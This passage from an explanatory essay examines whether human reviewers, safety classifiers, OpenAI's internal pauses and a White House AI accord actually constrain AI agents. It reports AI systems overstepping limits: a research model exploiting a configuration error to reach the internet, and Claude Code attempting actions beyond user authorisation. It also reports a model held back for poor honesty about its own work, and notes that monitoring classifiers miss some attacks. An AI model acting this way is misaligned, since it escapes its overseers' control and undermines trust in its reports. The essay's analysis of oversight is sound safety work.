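This helps only if the automated check works, so the check needs testing too. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested Anthropic's classifier with artificial attacks. After Anthropic improved the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 percent. Apollo kept some of the attacks secret so that Anthropic could not prepare for them, which makes the result more convincing. A customer who never sees such results has to trust that the classifier works, and the software's oversight could be only nominal.

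Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves before important changes to live systems, and warned in its earlier article that auto mode doesn't replace careful human review of critical infrastructure. The 13.6 percent figure comes from people clicking through a long series of requests. The experiment didn't test how many dangerous commands an expert would catch if she examined only five a day.

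People can also control an agent by limiting what it can access. If an agent has no access to a customer database, reviewers don't have to notice a command to delete the database. These limits also need maintenance and testing, but they don't depend on a reviewer staying attentive through a hundred requests.

### Does an institution's power change the outcome?

Companies and governments, like individual reviewers, can have nominal powers. The test is again to compare what happened with what would have happened without the power. Two attempts to control advanced AI in September 2026 look very different by this test.

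On 29 September, US President Donald Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the commitments are voluntary. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes a one-page document in which the companies agree to four layers of control: monitoring their models, setting up an internal team to check the monitoring, bringing in an outside auditor or evaluator, and having an independent board committee oversee the process.

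One purpose of the accord is to give companies, customers and the public greater confidence in advanced AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Trump told reporters he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", as quoted in ABP Live's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord*.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. A company could therefore choose a lenient auditor or an easy test. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* cites a report that the government will rely on the companies' assurances until it can assess their systems itself.

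The accord became more specific on 3 December, when officials met the companies. The White House said that each company would form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies will also "aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January. At the time of the meeting, no company appeared to have delayed a release or stopped a training run because of the accord, but the deadlines hadn't arrived, so its effective control was still unknown.

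OpenAI had already used its own power to stop training. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days, resuming on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

The pause in training led to security changes as well as a delay. OpenAI had AI agents search its research environments for weaknesses. The agents found weaknesses in almost every service that had given the models limited internet access. The company repaired software and tightened its networks. It now intends to train its most advanced models without internet access until it considers its safeguards adequate, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

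OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a new version of its most advanced model, in late September. It said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). People went about seven weeks without a model they would otherwise have had.

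Both decisions pass the test better than the accord does, but the accord can't have caused either. The pause began nine days before the signing, and Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported the shelved release one day before it. OpenAI made both decisions voluntarily and was free to reverse them. Outsiders could see that GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't released, but they have only OpenAI's word for why, and a company may also hold back a product because it isn't ready to compete.

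OpenAI's written rules are harder to judge. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company must halt further development of a model with "Critical" cyberattack abilities until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. GPT-6 Astra was the first model it put in this category, on 1 September. By late October it had released a second, GPT-6.1 Terra, to most paying ChatGPT users, with the protections built for Astra, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). This doesn't show that OpenAI broke the rule, which allows development to continue once the safeguards are specified. But OpenAI decides whether the safeguards are sufficient, and a model's release doesn't show whether the rule ever delayed it.

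| Power | What it had changed by early December 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | No known release or training run | Commitments, with the first deadlines at the end of December |
| OpenAI's September pause | Training stopped for 11 days and resumed without internet access | OpenAI's account |
| OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra | The model stayed unreleased, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed | The missing release, with OpenAI's explanation |
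| OpenAI's rule for Critical models | Unclear | OpenAI's own decision that its safeguards are enough |

Outside evaluators with enough access could make such accounts easier to check. In October, Anthropic announced that staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, would get "employee-like access" to its offices and internal systems, though not to some information, including its model designs. OpenAI ran a pilot with researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, but METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

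The same article reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and fear that the company will use the case as an excuse to close a channel to independent oversight. Whoever is right, evaluators who can't see or publish what matters have little influence on a decision, whatever their title. Companies also have legitimate secrets, so it matters whether the redactions cover trade secrets or the evaluator's conclusions.

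The power to refuse can change outcomes even when it is rarely used, so it is harder to test whether an institution has real control than whether a button does. The American court that approves foreign-intelligence surveillance rejected only 11 of almost 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012, and critics called it a rubber stamp. Its presiding judge replied in 2013 that, over three months, about 24 percent of applications were substantially changed after the court became involved. Similarly, AI companies might fix problems because they expect an audit. To find out whether they do, auditors would have to record what companies changed before each inspection, as well as what the auditors refused to approve.

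### The case for keeping weak review

A formal role can become a real one later. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that voluntary commitments like the accord can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. The signatories acknowledge that governments may eventually write the measures into law. A company that already has an audit team and a board committee could comply with such a law sooner than one that has to create them. A government task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027, which could be an occasion to ask for more.

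The history of human review gives some support to this hope. European regulators wrote that oversight had to be more than a token gesture, and the Amsterdam court later held Uber to something close to that standard. But the drivers had a law to invoke and a court that could order Uber to pay. People who want to strengthen the White House accord don't have either yet, so its formal roles might instead stay as they are while people cite them as progress.

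Weak reviewers still catch some errors. The testers stopped 143 dangerous commands despite their poor average. Anthropic also built one of its early test sets from 52 real cases in which Claude Code tried to do more than the user had authorised. Employees had refused some of these actions, and others were discovered only afterwards.

Whether to remove weak review therefore depends on what replaces it. The classifier stopped far more commands than the testers did, but removing permission requests without adding another check would stop none. The 13.6 percent figure is not enough reason to drop human approval without a measured alternative, which Green also wants from agencies before they rely on human oversight.

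Keeping weak review is also risky if people describe it as stronger than it is. Customers who are told that "a human is always in control" might do without another safeguard. A company could publish its reviewers' detection rate next to its claim that a human approves every action. Customers who read that "our reviewers catch about one dangerous command in seven" would know that they need another safeguard.

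Researchers could test whether nominal oversight has this effect by asking participants to act as managers who are about to use an AI agent. Each participant would get a fixed budget for safety checks and keep whatever they didn't spend. One group would have no human reviewer, a second would have a reviewer who catches 5 percent of dangerous actions, and a third would have the same reviewer and be told that rate. The agent would then attempt a set of planted harmful actions.

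If the second group bought fewer checks than the first and let more harm through, the experiment would show that a nominal reviewer can make a system less safe. If the third group bought as many checks as the first, publishing the detection rate would be an easy remedy. Equal results in all three groups would be evidence against the claim that weak reviewers displace better safeguards, at least among people who pay for those safeguards themselves.
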